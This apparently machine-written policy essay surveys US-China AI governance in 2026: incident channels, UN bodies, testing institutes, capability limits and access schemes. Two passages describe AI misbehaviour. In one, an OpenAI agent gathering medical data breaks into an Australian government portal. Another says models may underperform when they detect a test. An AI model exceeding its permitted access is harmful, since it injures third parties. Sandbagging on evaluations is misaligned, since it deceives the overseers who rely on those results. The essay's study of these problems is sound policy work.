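Anthropic argued that its models weren't reliable enough to choose targets by themselves, and that the law did not yet account for what AI can do. For example, US agencies can lawfully buy some data about Americans from commercial brokers, and AI could combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore have permitted some of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

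In August a federal court in California found that one of two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

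That reasoning could apply to almost any developer of a closed model. Anthropic told the courts that it could not alter or switch off a copy already running on the military's classified systems. But the military would still depend on the company for the next version, which might behave differently. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's control over its models as a threat, though in June the Commerce Department had relied on the same kind of control to get Claude Fable 5 switched off worldwide.

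The Pentagon could have found a more compliant supplier by ending Anthropic's contract and buying from someone else, but the designation also punished Anthropic for its terms. The limits may have mattered less than who set them. If Bessent's account is right, Trump agreed with Xi in November to something close to one of the limits the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic.

Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, it can't take them back, so it has very little say over military use. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted a Llama model from the American company Meta, although Meta's licence prohibited military uses.

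### The September agreement

China and the United States have also agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, four days before Xi's White House visit. The Americans wanted it to cover incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). That probably made agreement easier, since the two governments were far from a deal on chips.

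After the summit, the United States and China announced the result in very short, nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both governments promised a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's text still called it AI.

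The United States and China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Those communications could matter as much as the AI channel if a military system made a mistake, because officers on both sides would need to talk to each other to stop any shooting.

China's commerce ministry said that China and the US held their "first dialogue" on AI during September's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But CCTV News reports that the first meeting was in Geneva in May 2024. Officials had launched a dialogue, let it lapse and launched it again, which supports Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

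### What happened in November

On 10 November, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the United States and China would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump warned against regulation. After returning home, however, he announced that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, as the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Xinhua reported that the two countries would draft an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations as a whole.

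Neither government appears to have published joint rules or testing methods since. The agreement so far consists of the September texts, Bessent's account of the military understanding and promises of further work.

The channel may already exist. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood it was running. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had also found it unclear which incidents would count.

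People often compare the AI channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, but the AI channel lacks a rule for which incidents to report. Washington and Moscow added one in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. A duty officer could tell from that wording when to send a message.

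A channel also works only if the other side answers. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. And a government can report only what it knows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data broke into a portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. According to CCTV News, OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been in Beijing, the US government would have had nothing to report to China until August.

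### The Shanghai organisation

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 to offer other countries access to AI and a part in governing it. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She says Xi is betting that developing countries will find it attractive because they can't afford the best American models and distrust institutions they didn't help to build. China's earlier technology organisations weren't particularly successful, but she thinks this offer is better than most. She wants a broader range of countries to join before she believes it is working.

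The United States is absent, so the organisation has no authority over the developers of the most capable closed models. Its influence over Chinese developers depends on the Chinese government. If Kenya joined and wanted an unpublished model from Z.ai, it would need Z.ai's agreement and possibly an export licence, whatever the organisation decided. The Chinese commerce ministry's promise of easier exports for cooperation among members could therefore matter more to Kenya than a vote in the organisation. The promise also gives China a way to reward countries for joining, and the ministry can withdraw it.

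Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's offer matters to leaders of countries with no frontier developers, which is most of the world. But she doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on China. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

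### The United Nations

The UN includes almost every country, but its new AI bodies can only advise. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments, companies and researchers exchange views at the Dialogue, and its chairs summarise the discussion. Neither body can inspect a model or make a developer hand over information, and the resolution that created them excludes military uses from their work.

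The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, while 117 countries voted for it. The panel can still cite American research and include American experts, but it will struggle to learn what OpenAI's unreleased models can do if the US government discourages cooperation. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, has no seat at the UN.

In an article for Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), Li Yan, of a Chinese state think tank, counts more than 50 governance initiatives but finds that rules still lag well behind need. Li recommends using "small cooperation" to drive larger mechanisms. That seems sensible, since two laboratories can settle on a testing method much sooner than 193 governments can agree on how to respond to the results.

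### The network of national institutes

The closest thing to that small cooperation is a network of government AI institutes. Ten members founded it in November 2024, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The institutes compare methods and have run joint tests, including some in languages such as Swahili that large developers tend to test less.

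These institutes have the expertise that the UN bodies lack, but the network can't stop a release or require a developer to submit a model. It also doesn't include China, where developers make the best open models. China has its own AI safety association, a group of universities and state research bodies that opened in 2025. The network could invite the association to a joint test without making it a member.

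Kenya's membership could help the bank in Nairobi. A Kenyan tester could check how an open model handles Swahili letters about loans and ask colleagues in London what they found. But membership doesn't entitle Kenya to an American model that the US government has withheld.

### Shared tests before an open release

Governments could agree to test powerful models together before developers publish the weights. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 this way, through Moonshot's service.

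Testing through a developer's service has two drawbacks. The developer can record the questions, which might reveal secret test material or help it train the next model to pass. The published model might also differ from the one the institutes tested. To solve the second problem, the developer could give the testers a hash of its weights, and anyone who later downloaded the model could check that its hash was the same.

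The developer and the testers could protect the questions by putting the model and the test on a computer that neither controls, perhaps in Singapore, and releasing only the score. Both would have to trust whoever ran the computer, or inspect the computer together first. This is easier for an open model, since its developer plans to publish the weights in a few weeks anyway. Anthropic would have much more to lose by sending unreleased weights abroad, and American law might forbid it.

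Testers can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it can't. A model may perform below its ability if it detects the test, and criminals may later find a better way to use it. Testers should also include a version without safeguards, since users can remove them.

### Agreed limits on capability

Governments have to decide which results are too dangerous before they can act on a shared test. Xiaomeng Lu, also in the DigiChina forum, recalls that more than 200 prominent people, including AI researchers and former heads of state, asked the UN in 2025 to establish binding "red lines". She thinks safety may be one of the few subjects where American and Chinese interests begin to overlap.

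At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu (now Z.ai), committed to setting limits beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. But each company chooses its own limits, so two companies could test the same ability and reach opposite decisions.

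A common limit has to be precise. Governments would keep arguing over which models were "able to carry out a serious cyberattack". Suppose they agreed instead that no one should publish the weights of a model that completes a particular simulated attack at least half the time. If testers ran the simulation ten times, a model with a true success rate of 60% would have about a one-in-six chance of scoring below half, and its developer could then publish it. With a hundred runs, that chance would be less than one in fifty. A hundred runs would cost $4,600 at the $46 per attempt that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2. The agreement would also have to fix the number of runs in advance, or a developer could repeat the test until it got a lucky result.

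Such a limit would soon need revision because defenders improve, so an attack that worked in 2026 may fail in 2028. Governments could update the simulations every year while keeping them secret until after the test. They would still have to agree on what happens when a model exceeds the limit. China and the United States would each be reluctant to let the other delay its best companies, particularly if a false alarm cost a company months of sales.

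Limits on computing power are easier to verify, since inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing the weights. But the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, so developers would eventually be able to train dangerous models without exceeding a fixed limit. Officials could use the limit to decide which projects to examine more closely, but it couldn't replace the test.

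### Reporting incidents

Governments have agreed before to report accidents without giving away technology. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, they adopted a convention that requires a country to report a nuclear accident whose radiation could seriously affect another country. The country must share the time, place and nature of the accident and information that helps others protect themselves, but it doesn't have to hand over the reactor's blueprints. China and the United States are both parties to the convention.

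An AI version could require a government to report which systems an agent had attacked, when the attack began and how to block it. The report would not need to include model weights or secret test questions. Victims could help verify these reports, because they often keep their own records. Hugging Face announced the July break-in three days before OpenAI received the alert that led it to the cause. If a hospital reported an attack from a developer's machines and the developer had reported nothing, officials would know that someone had failed to look or to tell them.

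National rules would have to come first, so that governments hear about incidents in time to warn others. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. If agents broke into a foreign ministry and stole its files, the incident might not meet that definition.

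Incident reports would be much less complete for open models. If a criminal used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 against a bank, Z.ai would have nothing to report unless the bank told it about the attack. The bank's government could still share the attack's methods with other governments, as cybersecurity agencies already do.

### Access for poorer countries, with conditions

Several governments want to share AI more widely, usually on their own terms. The Trump administration promotes exports of complete American systems, including chips and models, to friendly countries. China offers open models and the Shanghai organisation. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build skills and obtain data and computing power. The fund would reduce dependence on the United States and China, but a single large American technology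 company spends far more than that on data centres in a year.

A supplier could attach safety conditions to access. For example, Kenya might receive discounted computing power for hospitals and universities if the data centre kept records, cut off abusive customers and let Kenyan inspectors examine its controls. Inspectors could verify compliance without reading patients' letters by sampling security records and sending test requests that the centre should block. They couldn't verify conditions on a model that a student had copied to a laptop, so conditions work much better for hosted models and large computers than for published weights.

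The supplier should accept conditions too, since the bank's main worry is that somebody will cut it off. Nuclear fuel again offers a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their usual supply for reasons unrelated to technology or commerce. A country can draw on the reserve only if it meets the agency's safety and inspection requirements. The reserve gives countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

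A trusted country could likewise hold a sealed copy of a closed model and run it for hospitals and banks if the developer's government ended the service for political reasons. The developer would publish a hash of the model so that inspectors could check the copy, and the host would keep the weights private. This would give them much of the security of an open model without also giving criminals a copy. But the host's computers would become an obvious target for thieves and spies, and the developer's government would have to let the weights leave the country.

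The hardest decision would be when to use the reserve. During the June ban, customers would have asked for it immediately, and the US government would have objected that Fable was dangerous and that running a second copy would defeat the purpose of the order. Someone outside both governments would have had to judge a secret security claim within days, and no existing body has the authority to do that.
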